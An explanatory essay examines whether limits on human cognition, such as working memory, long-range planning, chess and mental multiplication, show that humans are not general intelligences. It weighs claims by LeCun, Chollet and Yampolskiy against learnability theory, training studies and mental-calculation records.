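# Do Human Cognitive Limits Show That Humans Are Not General Intelligences?

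## The claim that humans are not general intelligences

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could learn and carry out a very wide range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. AI researchers have never agreed on how wide the range must be, and many define it by comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these definitions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, requires it to do almost any cognitive task a human can do. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

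Those who measure generality against people in this way normally assume that people are general. Several AI researchers deny this. They think humans are specialised, good at the kinds of task evolution fitted them for and bad at most others, and that people overlook this because they rarely think of the tasks they fail at. As evidence, these researchers usually list things people do badly: planning more than a few years ahead, multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, finding the longest route through a set of points, and reasoning about four-dimensional space. If they are right, a machine that equalled a person in every respect would still not be a general intelligence, and a laboratory trying to build one would be aiming at something well beyond human ability.

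### LeCun's remarks and Chollet's paper

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has made the claim in public for years. In 2019, when he was chief AI scientist at Facebook, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun* that he objected to the term AGI because it implies that human intelligence is general, when it is "nothing like general". Asked why it feels general, LeCun answered that people cannot imagine tasks outside their own comprehension, so they mistake being general over everything they can apprehend for being general without qualification. He gave the example of a container of gas. A physicist describes it with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and calls the rest of the molecules' motion heat. LeCun said that motion might have strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive. He also offered a thought experiment about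 scrambling the fibres of the optic nerve.

He has since repeated the point. At a machine learning conference in 2020, according to VentureBeat's *Self-supervised learning is the key to human-level intelligence*, he said that one could speak of rat-level, cat-level, dog-level or human-level intelligence, but not of artificial general intelligence. The Next Web (2024) quoted him as saying that human intelligence is "nowhere near general". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI a misnomer for the same reason and said that Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence".

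Much of this is an objection to terminology. LeCun does not doubt that machines can reach human-level intelligence. A commenter on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* found it odd that he denies there is any such thing as AGI while expecting machines to surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, since most people would call such machines AGI.

The four examples come from a more careful source, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a way to measure intelligence that would be fair to both people and machines, so he had to decide what "general" should mean. He began with the g factor, the common ability that psychologists infer from the finding that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists place g at the top of their hierarchy of mental abilities.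 Chollet asked whether g is general in an absolute sense, so that it would carry over to every task in the universe, or is only a broad ability for things humans do. Test results cannot decide this, because the people who design intelligence tests include only tasks that humans can perform.

Chollet answers with a comparison to physical fitness. If a group of people took a battery of physical tests, such as a sprint, a marathon, sit-ups and basketball throws, their results should correlate, and one could speak of a physical g factor. Nobody would conclude from this that a very fit person can handle any physical task. The human body evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but it cannot function on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human cognition follows the same pattern. Because evolution selected for adaptability, people can learn things far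 removed from the problems that shaped the mind, such as linear algebra and piano-playing, but the mind remains unadapted to the large majority of conceivable tasks.

Chollet regards two of his examples as obvious: problems that require planning more than a few years ahead, and problems that need a large working memory (the store in which a person holds material while thinking about it), such as multiplying ten-digit numbers. The others concern what he calls priors, the built-in assumptions that make a learner quick on some problems and slow on others. In the Traveling Salesperson Problem, the solver looks for the shortest closed route that visits every point in a set once. People can do this nearly optimally by eye when the points are few and lie on a flat surface, because the task resembles finding one's way about. Chollet writes that when the goal is changed to finding the longest route,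 their performance degrades severely, to below that of one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. The last example is "dimensional bias". People are excellent at navigation and shape-packing in two dimensions, much weaker in three, and "effectively unable" to cope in four or more.

Chollet concludes from this that general intelligence is a matter of degree. The degree depends on the scope of tasks on which a system is judged, how efficiently it turns its priors and experience into new skills within that scope, and how much the tasks differ from those it has met before. He therefore thinks researchers should choose a scope rather than aim for general intelligence in the absolute. In his view, the human scope is the sensible choice because it is the only one they can meaningfully assess at present.

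### From "performs poorly" to "unlearnable"

Eight months later, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, used the same examples for a different purpose, to try to prove that human-level AI and AGI are different things. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) first imagines that a company unveils a human-level AI, which fails when a customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913. The makers explain that most people cannot do this either, so the machine is performing as advertised. He then sorts tasks into three groups. Some are easy for people, such as walking and understanding speech. Some are hard but possible for those with talent who work at them, such as playing Go or the violin. The rest are impossible for humans to learn efficiently, and he thinks people ignore these because they mostly do not know they exist.

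For the group of impossible tasks, Yampolskiy cites LeCun's optic nerve example and then Chollet, whom he presents as elaborating on "human unlearnable tasks". That label is Yampolskiy's, and Chollet's passage is about tasks to which the human intellect is not adapted. Chollet writes that people "perform poorly" on very large or unfamiliar routing problems, often no better than random search. Yampolskiy assembled his quotation from several places, and he uses an ellipsis to omit this sentence and Chollet's remark that people solve small versions of the problem very efficiently. He also quotes Chollet as saying that innate priors determine which categories of skill people can acquire, but Chollet's next paragraph begins by denying that these priors limit human generalisation and calls them its source.

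The change of wording matters because a person can fail at a task in at least three ways. They may do it badly without practice, as everyone plays the violin badly on the first day. They may be unable to learn it, however many years they spend on it. Or they may be unable to do it even with tools, unlike someone who cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head but can do so in a few minutes with a pencil. Chollet's examples, as he words them, mostly establish the first kind of failure. Four-dimensional reasoning is the exception, since "effectively unable" comes close to a claim of incapacity, though even there he does not discuss what training might achieve. He grants in a footnote to the passage that people working together over time, or with external resources, become more general, but only incrementally and never universally so. Yampolskiy's unlearnable tasks belong to the second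 kind, and he specifies that he means humans without computers.

Chollet and Yampolskiy also reach different conclusions. Chollet's examples lead him to treat generality as a matter of degree. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet's denial that general intelligence is a "binary property", but a few lines later reaches the binary verdict that humans are not the equivalent of an AGI. The two positions are partly compatible, since a person could hold that generality comes in degrees and that humans fall short of the top of the scale. Evidence that people do certain things badly is enough to show that they fall short in degree, but much more is needed to show that there is something no person could ever learn.

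### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

The claim reached a wider public in December 2025, when LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his verdict in its title. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in whatever it is learning about, but maintained that brains are extremely general because a system built like them could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They also discussed chess, which LeCun thinks humans are terrible at, while Hassabis thinks it is amazing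 that humans invented it. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

LeCun set out his side of the dispute in a February 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Its first position is that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two things people may mean when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, from planning and locomotion to abstract thought. The other is that a human can specialise in any given task, such as medicine, mathematics or plumbing. They object that the reasoning is circular in both cases, because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it. They accept Hassabis's distinction but say that humans are neither universal nor general in his sense, because a person with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a small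 fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues would give up the term AGI and aim instead at what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's approach, as they acknowledge, and their picture of human ability is hardly different from his, since they too describe people as able to learn a wide range of incredible things. Chollet says that human intelligence is general "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. So part of the disagreement is about what "general" can mean, which no experiment on humans could settle.

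LeCun still moves between the kinds of failure. The Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reported that, speaking in India the same month, he gave route planning, chess and equation solving as examples of things humans are terrible at. People learn all three, though they do them worse than computers. His scrambled optic nerve example concerned a different failure, since his point there was that the brain would never learn to see as well as it does now.

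### Three senses of "general"

Much of the argument depends on how broad a range of tasks each writer has in mind. The broadest standard is universal intelligence. In Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 version, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals across all computable environments, meaning every environment a computer program could simulate. Chollet's "universality" is somewhat narrower, covering any task that something could practically tackle in this universe. Nobody in the dispute claims that people meet either standard.

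In a much more modest sense, a general intelligence is one that can learn and solve tasks across the full range of human activity, including tasks new to it. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for this sense, and Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system that can do nearly any human cognitive task has the same scope. Humans meet this standard more or less by definition. For this reason, Goldfeder and colleagues find it empty, and Chollet, who chose it deliberately, warns that it is general only relative to humans.

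The remaining sense is comparative. On this view, one system is more general than another if it learns efficiently over a wider scope or copes with greater novelty. Dogs, people and some future machine would all have a place on the scale. Whether humans are general would then depend on what they are compared with, just as whether a person is tall depends on the comparison.

Hassabis's remark about learning anything computable does not quite fit any of these. It covers as wide a range as universal intelligence, but it describes what an architecture could do with unlimited time and memory, while Legg and Hutter's measure is of how well an agent actually performs.

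### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy explicitly uses "general" in a universal sense, in which an agent is general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He credits humans with "limited domain generality", meaning that they are general within some domains but not all. He says the same of dolphins, elephants and mice, whose domains partly overlap with human ones. He claims that humans cannot learn animal "languages" and that animals cannot learn chess. In his view, only an AGI would cover every domain that any agent could learn.

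1. An agent is not a general intelligence if there is something it could not learn that another agent could learn.
2. There are tasks that no human could learn and that some other agent could learn.
3. Therefore humans are not general intelligences.

A single task would satisfy the second premise if some agent could learn to do it but no human could. A problem that no agent could learn to solve would not count against humans, and neither would one that only a few people can solve. Yampolskiy's candidates are the cases from LeCun and Chollet, along with some things that AI systems could already do in 2020, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling a person's age and sex from a photograph of the retina. He promises a proof in his abstract, but he states this step only as a conditional, saying that humans are not the equivalent of an AGI "if such tasks are in fact impossible"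 for any human to perform.

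## What it takes for a task to be unlearnable by humans

Whether any task satisfies the second premise of Yampolskiy's argument depends on what counts as learning it. Here, a task is human-unlearnable if no person could reach a stated standard on it, even with a lifetime of practice, under stated rules about tools. This definition leaves four choices open, and each can affect whether any task qualifies.

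Whether a task counts as unlearnable depends partly on the standard of success. In his optic nerve example, LeCun claimed only that a brain behind a scrambled nerve would never see as well as an ordinary one, which leaves open that it would see something. Yampolskiy's standard is much lower. He writes that people without computers lack the abilities he has in mind "to any degree", so a person who did slightly better than chance would be a counterexample. The answer also depends on the time allowed. Yampolskiy allows 120 years, an optimistic human lifespan, but also describes these tasks as impossible to learn "efficiently", so a person who learned one slowly might still count as having failed.

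The conditions on tools have to cover both learning and performance. A chess player who trains with a computer and then competes alone has used a tool only for learning. Finally, a task is human-unlearnable only if no human can learn it. Yampolskiy remarks that only a tiny fraction of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics. Such research is not human-unlearnable, because some people do learn it. A set of skills can also be unlearnable when each skill in it is learnable. He counts translation between hundreds of languages among the things no individual can learn. Each of those languages has human speakers, but if a gifted linguist needed a year for each language, 200 languages would take 200 years.

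### Five cases

Tasks that people cannot do, or do badly, fall into five groups.

1. No algorithm exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.
2. An algorithm exists, but no physical machine could finish running it. It is easy to describe how to list every subset of 400 objects, but there are about 10¹²⁰ subsets, and the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms.
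3. A machine could learn the task, but no unaided human could.
4. People can do it after training, though beginners fail. Yampolskiy himself mentions in a footnote that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi.
5. People can do it, but a machine does it better.

To support his argument, a task must be learnable by a machine but not by any unaided human. If people succeed after training, even if less well than a machine, they have learned the task. An untrained person fails in the same way whether or not training would have helped, so to find out whether a task is unlearnable, a researcher must either train people and see what happens or find an argument that no amount of practice would be enough.

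### What learning theory can and cannot settle

An argument that humans cannot learn some task might draw on computer science's mathematical theory of what is learnable. In 1967 Mark Gold proposed a model called identification in the limit. A learner receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time, in any order, with every sentence appearing at least once. After each sentence, it guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

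Gold proved that no learner can eventually identify every language in a class from example sentences alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. If a learner can identify the infinite language, there must be some finite run of its sentences after which the learner guesses that language and no further sentence from it would change the guess. But the sentences in that run make up a finite language, which is also in the class. If the learner receives that run and then only the same sentences repeated for ever, it will keep guessing the infinite language and never settle on the finite one. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) extends Gold's result to other settings.

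Valiant (1984) introduced a later model in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asking which classes of concepts a learner could acquire in a reasonable number of steps. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the definition now in use. A concept labels every object 0 or 1, as a child might sort pictures into dogs and other things. The learner sees labeled objects drawn at random from an unknown probability distribution and produces its own rule for labeling objects. The learner is "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule has at most an ε chance of mislabeling a new object drawn from the same distribution. It must do this for every concept in the class, every distribution, and any ε and δ above zero, within limits on examples and running time that depend on how small ε and δ are.

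In both models, any single language or concept is trivially learnable. A program that answers "English" whatever it receives identifies English perfectly, and a program with f already written into it makes no errors. When theorists prove a class unlearnable, they prove that no single learner can learn all its members. Yampolskiy asks instead about one particular learner, a human being, and one task. So neither theory can show that a particular task is beyond people.

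Servedio points out that if a fresh coin toss decided every label, no learner could predict future labels, because the past ones carry no information about them. If someone tosses the coins once and writes the results down, a learner can memorise them, but there is no quicker way to learn them. We can estimate how long memorising takes.

### A table too long to memorise

To show that humans cannot learn a task, Yampolskiy suggests, roughly, estimating how fast an average person can process the material, then showing that 120 years would not be enough and that a computer needs only seconds. He does not work through an example, but one such task would be to memorize a long numbered table, with each entry set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and give the correct entry for any number.

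Suppose each entry in a table is one bit, a 0 or a 1, and a person needs ten seconds to learn it. A table of 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, would take about 121 days without sleep, or a year at eight hours a day. That may be possible. For comparison, 100,000 digits of pi carry about 330,000 bits (about 3.3 per digit), nearly a third of the table. A table of 2⁴⁰ entries, about 1.1 trillion, would take about 350,000 years without sleep. A computer can store that table in about 137 gigabytes and, reading a gigabyte a second, copy it in just over two minutes.

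The ten seconds is an assumption, and probably too slow for a trained memoriser. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how fast people process information in tasks from typing to video games, and put the general rate at about 10 bits per second. The record holder in a five-minute memory contest recalled 1,467 binary digits, or about 5 per second. At that pace, someone who memorised day and night and never forgot anything would need about 7,000 years for the larger table. At 50 bits per second, the highest rate in their collection (for recognising objects), it would take about 700 years. Finishing in 120 years would require absorbing about 290 bits per second without a break.

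According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski disputed the figure of 10 bits per second, objecting that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Memorising a table is deliberate, so their objection does not affect this case.

A human learner may run out of time long before running out of storage. Zheng and Meister put an upper bound of 50 terabytes on what the brain's connections could hold, over 300 times the size of the table, though they consider this a vast overestimate. They also calculate that a person who took in about 10 bits per second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

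Lowering the standard of success hardly helps. Someone who has memorised a fraction p of the table and guesses the rest gets p + (1 − p)/2 of the answers right on average. At ten seconds an entry, a person could memorise about 0.03% of the larger table in 120 years, which gives a score of 50.02%. Even a score of 51% would require memorising 2% of the table, which would take about 7,000 years.

So human-unlearnable tasks exist, and the second premise of Yampolskiy's argument is true. The proof does not rely on the famous examples about planning, mental multiplication, longest routes or four dimensions. But it proves less about people than he wants, because the task involves no thinking and the same argument applies to computers. A machine that can store only 137 gigabytes cannot learn a random table of 2⁴¹ entries, though a machine with twice the storage can. By his definition, then, no finite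 machine is a general intelligence either. Showing a limit on human thought in particular would require a task with a pattern that a machine can learn to use and people cannot.

### Faces, keystrokes and retinas

Yampolskiy's own list of things machines could already do in 2020 is more promising in this respect. It includes recovering passwords from the sound of typing, identifying a person's sex from retinal photographs, and estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice. He writes that if a human could do such things, people would regard them as a magician.

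Some items on the list reflect limits of the senses. These include communicating by heat or by the electromagnetic signals that a computer emits as it writes to memory, and using lightbulbs and hard drives as microphones. People have no organ that detects radio waves, but a computer without the right sensor could not detect them either. If an instrument turned the signals into audible clicks, a person might well learn to read them, as telegraph operators learned Morse code. Failing at these tasks is therefore no evidence about what people can think or learn.

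People can hear typing, but *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* describes the clicks of different keys as sounding very similar to a human listener. It reports that a neural network learned to tell them apart after training on recordings labelled with the correct key. There seems to be no study in which people practised on the same kind of labelled recordings for weeks or months, so nobody knows whether they can't tell the keys apart because of their hearing or because they have never tried to learn.

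Even untrained people may have a slight ability to match faces with voices. In *Matching novel face and voice identity using static and dynamic facial images*, Smith, Dunn and colleagues (2016) played participants an unfamiliar voice and asked which of two faces it belonged to, or showed them a face and asked which of two voices matched. Participants beat chance when the faces were moving and speaking, but not when they were still. *Explaining face-voice matching decisions* found performance at chance and concluded that the ability is probably weak and does not extend to everyone's face and voice. Choosing between two faces is also much easier than estimating a face from speech alone. But people can usually hear whether a speaker is a child or an adult, which narrows down the face, so "to any degree" is too strong. *Unimodal and cross-modal identity judgements using an audio-visual sorting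 task* did train people, but by showing them which faces and voices went together, which teaches them to recognise particular individuals rather than to match strangers.

The best evidence concerns retinal photographs. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues built a network that learned to tell men's retinas from women's using about 1.78 million images. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports the network's score as 0.97, which is the probability that it ranks a random man's image and a random woman's image in the right order. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, which reports another successful network, states that clinicians were unaware of any distinct differences between male and female retinas.

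Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to teach people to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. They first trained a network on a few thousand images and studied which parts of the retina influenced its answers. From this they made 14 guesses about how the sexes differ and tested them on new photographs. The photographs supported five, including that men have longer and more branching blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no medical expertise, in about 15 minutes of training that consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback.

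Before training, the ophthalmologists picked the man's retina from a pair 51.6% of the time and the other participants 52.0%, neither reliably better than guessing. Afterwards they scored 65.9% and 66.2%. The network that the researchers had taken their clues from would have ranked between 66% and 73% of such pairs correctly, depending on the set of images. So in a quarter of an hour people learned to do the task roughly as well as that network, but they were still far less accurate than the network trained on 1.78 million images.

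Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, had less success with an online quiz. They gave 210 people a tutorial on features such as the angles between blood vessels, then 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images without. The average score was 54%, compared with 82.9% for their network. The best participants scored about 70%, but with only 50 test images each, the best of 210 people would score about that well by guessing. The average is more reliable, and it was significantly above chance, but only slightly. Dieck and colleagues suspect that the network also uses features that people don't know about and perhaps can't even conceive of.

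They may be right, but nobody has given a person nearly as much practice as the network had. At ten seconds each, someone could look through all 1.78 million images in less than two years of eight-hour days. That fits within a lifetime, so Yampolskiy's test, which ruled out the larger random table, does not rule out this task. The training studies do refute the claim that people cannot learn the skill at all.

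The hard part may also be discovering what to look for. Delavari and colleagues compare their result with a study of chick sexing, telling male from female day-old chicks, which people thought required long experience. Once Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, they quickly did as well as professionals. In the retinal study, a network helped to find the features, and people then judged the photographs without its help. Someone who forbids machines as teachers could still say that unaided humans had not learned the task. But forbidding them would be odd for Yampolskiy, whose definition of generality concerns what an agent can learn and does not exclude teachers.

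### Being bad at chess

Chess raises a different problem, because people obviously can learn it. LeCun's explanation for why they are so bad at it, as The Decoder quotes him, is that they cannot explore the tree of possible moves fast enough or hold enough of it in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is "actually any good at chess". They answer that he is good only by human standards. The best computers play far better, and with modern machines it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that people cannot adapt to chess at a high level, and add that many animals do things people cannot do well, such as echolocation. (Some blind people do learn to get about by listening to the echoes of their own tongue clicks, though much less precisely than a bat.)

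In a reply reported by The Decoder, Hassabis grants that Carlsen may not play optimally, since he has finite memory and limited time for each move. But he is impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering can play chess as Carlsen does, let alone invent the game, science and the Boeing 747. This is a good point about the range of human abilities, but it does not contradict LeCun's, because people could have invented a game that they play badly.

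The better reply is that a person can have learned a game and still play it worse than a machine. Carlsen has plainly learned chess by any standard that doesn't compare him with computers. If learning chess requires beating the best program, then chess probably is human-unlearnable. But if an agent must match the best player to count as having learned a game, every program except the strongest has also failed to learn chess, and a program that passed last year may fail this year without having changed. On that standard, calling chess unlearnable for a player means little more than that a better player exists. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that "good at chess" is relative to a comparison group, and this is as true of machines as of Carlsen.

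People can also learn from the machines that beat them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which Hassabis co-wrote, looked for chess ideas in the program AlphaZero that human players lacked. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to plans, discarded those also found in human games, and kept those that helped another AI system choose moves. They then found positions that illustrated each idea and gave them to four top grandmasters as puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

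After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters chose moves like AlphaZero's more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. But four players is a very small sample, and solving puzzles is much easier than playing at AlphaZero's level. Schut and colleagues distinguish a machine's computing power from its knowledge as sources of its strength, and their experiment was about teaching the knowledge. The grandmasters did not learn to search faster. Zheng and Meister note that even players of their strength consider possible moves one at a time, so LeCun's explanation of why people lose to computers still holds.

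## Working memory and planning far ahead

LeCun blames people's weakness at chess partly on how little of the game they can hold in memory. Chollet similarly says the human mind is unsuited to multiplying ten-digit numbers because the task requires a large working memory. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, material in working memory, such as a telephone number someone is about to dial, lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps repeating it.

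In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory holds seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan later revised the estimate to four chunks, plus or minus one. A chunk is a group of items that a person already knows as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for anyone who recognises the groups.

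Miller's number is higher largely because people silently repeat a list as they hear it. When Chen and Cowan prevented this, people recalled about three chunks however long the list was. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that it made no difference whether a chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. The limit also varies with the material. People can repeat about eight digits or six concrete words, but can hold only four or five colours, or one or two shaded cubes.

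Psychologists still disagree about whether a single pool of attention or several separate stores set the limit on working memory. By any of the estimates of its size, multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally looks hopeless, because a person who tried to hold the 20 digits as unrelated items would exceed the limit before starting to multiply.

### Learning to repeat 80 digits

A person's digit span is the longest list of digits they can repeat back in order. Psychologists took its narrow range as a sign of a fixed limit on human memory, and few had studied how practice affects it. In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) describe training one undergraduate for more than 250 hours over two years. His memory and intelligence were average for a college student. Ericsson later named him as Steve Faloon in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*.

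An experimenter read Faloon random digits at one per second, and he repeated them. If he was right, the next list was one digit longer, and if he was wrong, it was one digit shorter. After each list he described what he had been thinking.

On the fourth day Faloon explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped by four standard deviations. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he had begun to think of the digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups could not be times, so he later added ages and dates, such as a very old man of 89.6 years for 896 and near the end of the Second World War for 1943. By the end of the two years he could repeat about 80 digits, and Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, put his best at 82. They also taught his system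 to a second person, who reached 68 after 286 sessions.

Faloon did this by storing most of the digits in long-term memory, which has no comparable limit on what it can hold. He already knew what a near-record mile time was, so he could link four digits to it at once and free his working memory for the next group. He could not reliably keep more than three or four groups in order, so he arranged them in clusters, and the clusters in larger clusters. To recall the list, he worked through this structure from the top.

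Chase and Ericsson tested the explanation in several ways. Before Faloon had begun to use ages, they gave him lists that could not be read as running times, and his average span fell by about 20%. On the first lists of that day, his span was almost back to where it had started. When every group could be a running time, his span rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5. In another test, he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and repeating it. This should have erased anything he was holding only in short-term memory, but he lost little more than the last group of digits. At the start of the training, he could remember almost none of the digits he had heard in an hour's session, but by the end he could recall over 90% of them.

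Faloon's short-term memory does not seem to have grown. He never put more than five digits in a coded group, and after three months of practice his span for consonants was about six, which is ordinary. This part of the result supports Chollet, since the basic limit did not change and the training did not improve his memory for letters. But it also shows why the size of working memory is a poor guide to what a person can learn to do. Before Faloon found his method, his span of seven would have suggested that no amount of practice could get him to 80. Memory competitors have since gone much further. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* gives the record for digits spoken at one per second as 456, set by Lance Tschirhart in 2015.

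### Multiplying ten-digit numbers

To multiply two ten-digit numbers, a person must do 100 one-digit multiplications, because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. Each is easy for anyone who knows the times tables, but keeping track of the results is hard. The method most people learn at school produces ten rows of up to 11 digits each, which they add together at the end. Without paper, they would have to remember as many as 110 digits, more than Faloon ever managed.

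Most advanced mental calculators use a different method, called cross-multiplication, which World Mental Calculation's *Basic Method* explains. They do the same one-digit multiplications in a different order. They take all the products that contribute to the last digit of the answer, then all those that contribute to the next digit, and so on, adding up each group as they go. Yampolskiy's imaginary customer asked for 317 × 913, which takes nine one-digit products:

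| Place | One-digit products | Total with carry | Digit of answer | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×3 = 21 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Tens | 1×3 + 7×1 = 10 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3×3 + 1×1 + 7×9 = 73 | 74 | 4 | 7 |
| Thousands | 3×1 + 1×9 = 12 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 3×9 = 27 | 28 | 28 | none |

The answer is 289,421. Three products go in the hundreds row: hundreds times units, tens times tens, and units times hundreds. Adding the 1 carried from the tens gives 74, so the hundreds digit is 4 and the 7 carries over. The person calculating can then forget everything about that row except the 7.

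In the general rule, aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers at places i and j, counted from the right starting at 0 for the units. The total at place k is the carry from the previous place plus every product aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k. The last digit of that total is the answer's digit at place k, and the rest is carried to the next place. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes one product at the units, two at the next place, and so on up to ten in the middle and back down to one, for a total of 100 products.

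This method keeps the amount to remember small. Even if all 20 digits are nines, the running total never exceeds 890 and the carry never exceeds 89. At any moment, the person calculating has to remember a number of at most three digits, the product they are about to add, and their place in the sequence. That is roughly what Cowan's estimate allows. Longer numbers require many more steps but hardly any more memory.

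All this assumes that the calculator can see the two numbers and write down each digit of the answer as they work it out. Contests allow both. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is a standard event at the Mental Calculation World Cup. Under the 2024 rules, *Les règles pour le Championnat du Monde de Calcul Mental 2024*, competitors get the problems on paper and have ten minutes to solve as many as they can. They may write only the answers, with no working or intermediate results, and may not use corrections to make notes.

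Aaryan Shukla of India won the event at 14, with 17 points in the first round and 25 in the second, according to the results in *Mental Calculation World Cup*. He therefore averaged no more than 24 seconds per problem in the second round. But the task is hard even for people who enter such contests. More than half of the 33 entrants scored two points or fewer in their better round.

The speed record for multiplying ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in a row without an error was 13 minutes in 2006. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* lists about 20 successive improvements, down to the 2 minutes 25.4 seconds Shukla achieved in Dubai in December 2024. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* gives 2 minutes 35.41 seconds for the same day. Either time is equivalent to more than four one-digit products a second. At that pace, he would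 need about 25 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers.

Ten-digit multiplication is not a standard contest event, but people have done calculations at least as hard. Infobae's *La historia de Aaryan Shukla* (2026) reports that Shukla also did ten divisions of 20-digit numbers by ten-digit numbers in a total of 5 minutes 42 seconds, which is essentially ten-digit multiplication in reverse. In the nineteenth century, Zacharias Dase multiplied two 20-digit numbers in 6 minutes and two 100-digit numbers in 8 hours 45 minutes, according to MacTutor's *Memory, mental arithmetic and mathematics*. The 100-digit multiplication involves 10,000 one-digit products. Carl Friedrich Gauss remarked that someone skilled in calculation could have done it in about half the time with pencil and paper. Dase did not work under modern contest rules, but his results are historically accepted.

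The case for human ability here does not depend on Shakuntala Devi's more famous feat, which is in doubt. In 1980 she reportedly multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. Guinness World Records' *Human computation* notes that some experts refused to believe it because it was so far beyond what anyone else had done under supervision. At Shukla's record pace, the same problem would take 35 to 40 seconds, so Devi's time looks more believable now than it did then.

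Competitors have the two numbers and the finished part of the answer on paper, so one could object that they are not working entirely in their heads. Without the paper, they would have to remember the 20 digits of the question and up to 20 digits of the answer. Faloon could repeat 22 digits after 39 days of practice, so a trained memory could hold that many. It is less clear that a person could do so while also calculating. When Chase and Ericsson made Faloon repeat a spoken letter after each group of digits, his span fell by 35%, to about 20, and multiplying is much more distracting than repeating a letter.

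There is some evidence that people have multiplied large numbers entirely in their heads. George Bidder, a calculating prodigy born in 1806, wrote that if he had to multiply two nine-digit numbers, he would need to hear them only once. He found numbers much harder to memorise from paper than from speech, so seeing the problem did not help him much. This is his own account, not a supervised test. The mathematician Alexander Aitken, who began practising in earnest at about 15, thought this kind of memory set mental calculators apart. He could put a result aside and recall it correctly later, whereas an ordinary person "forgets the stages in between".

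Ten-digit multiplication is therefore trainable, at least when the numbers are in view and possibly when they are not. Chollet is still right that the human mind is badly adapted to it. Shukla practises for five or six hours a day, or about 2,000 hours a year, to do something a calculator does instantly. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, so needing this much practice counts as a weakness, but it doesn't support the claim that the task is unlearnable.

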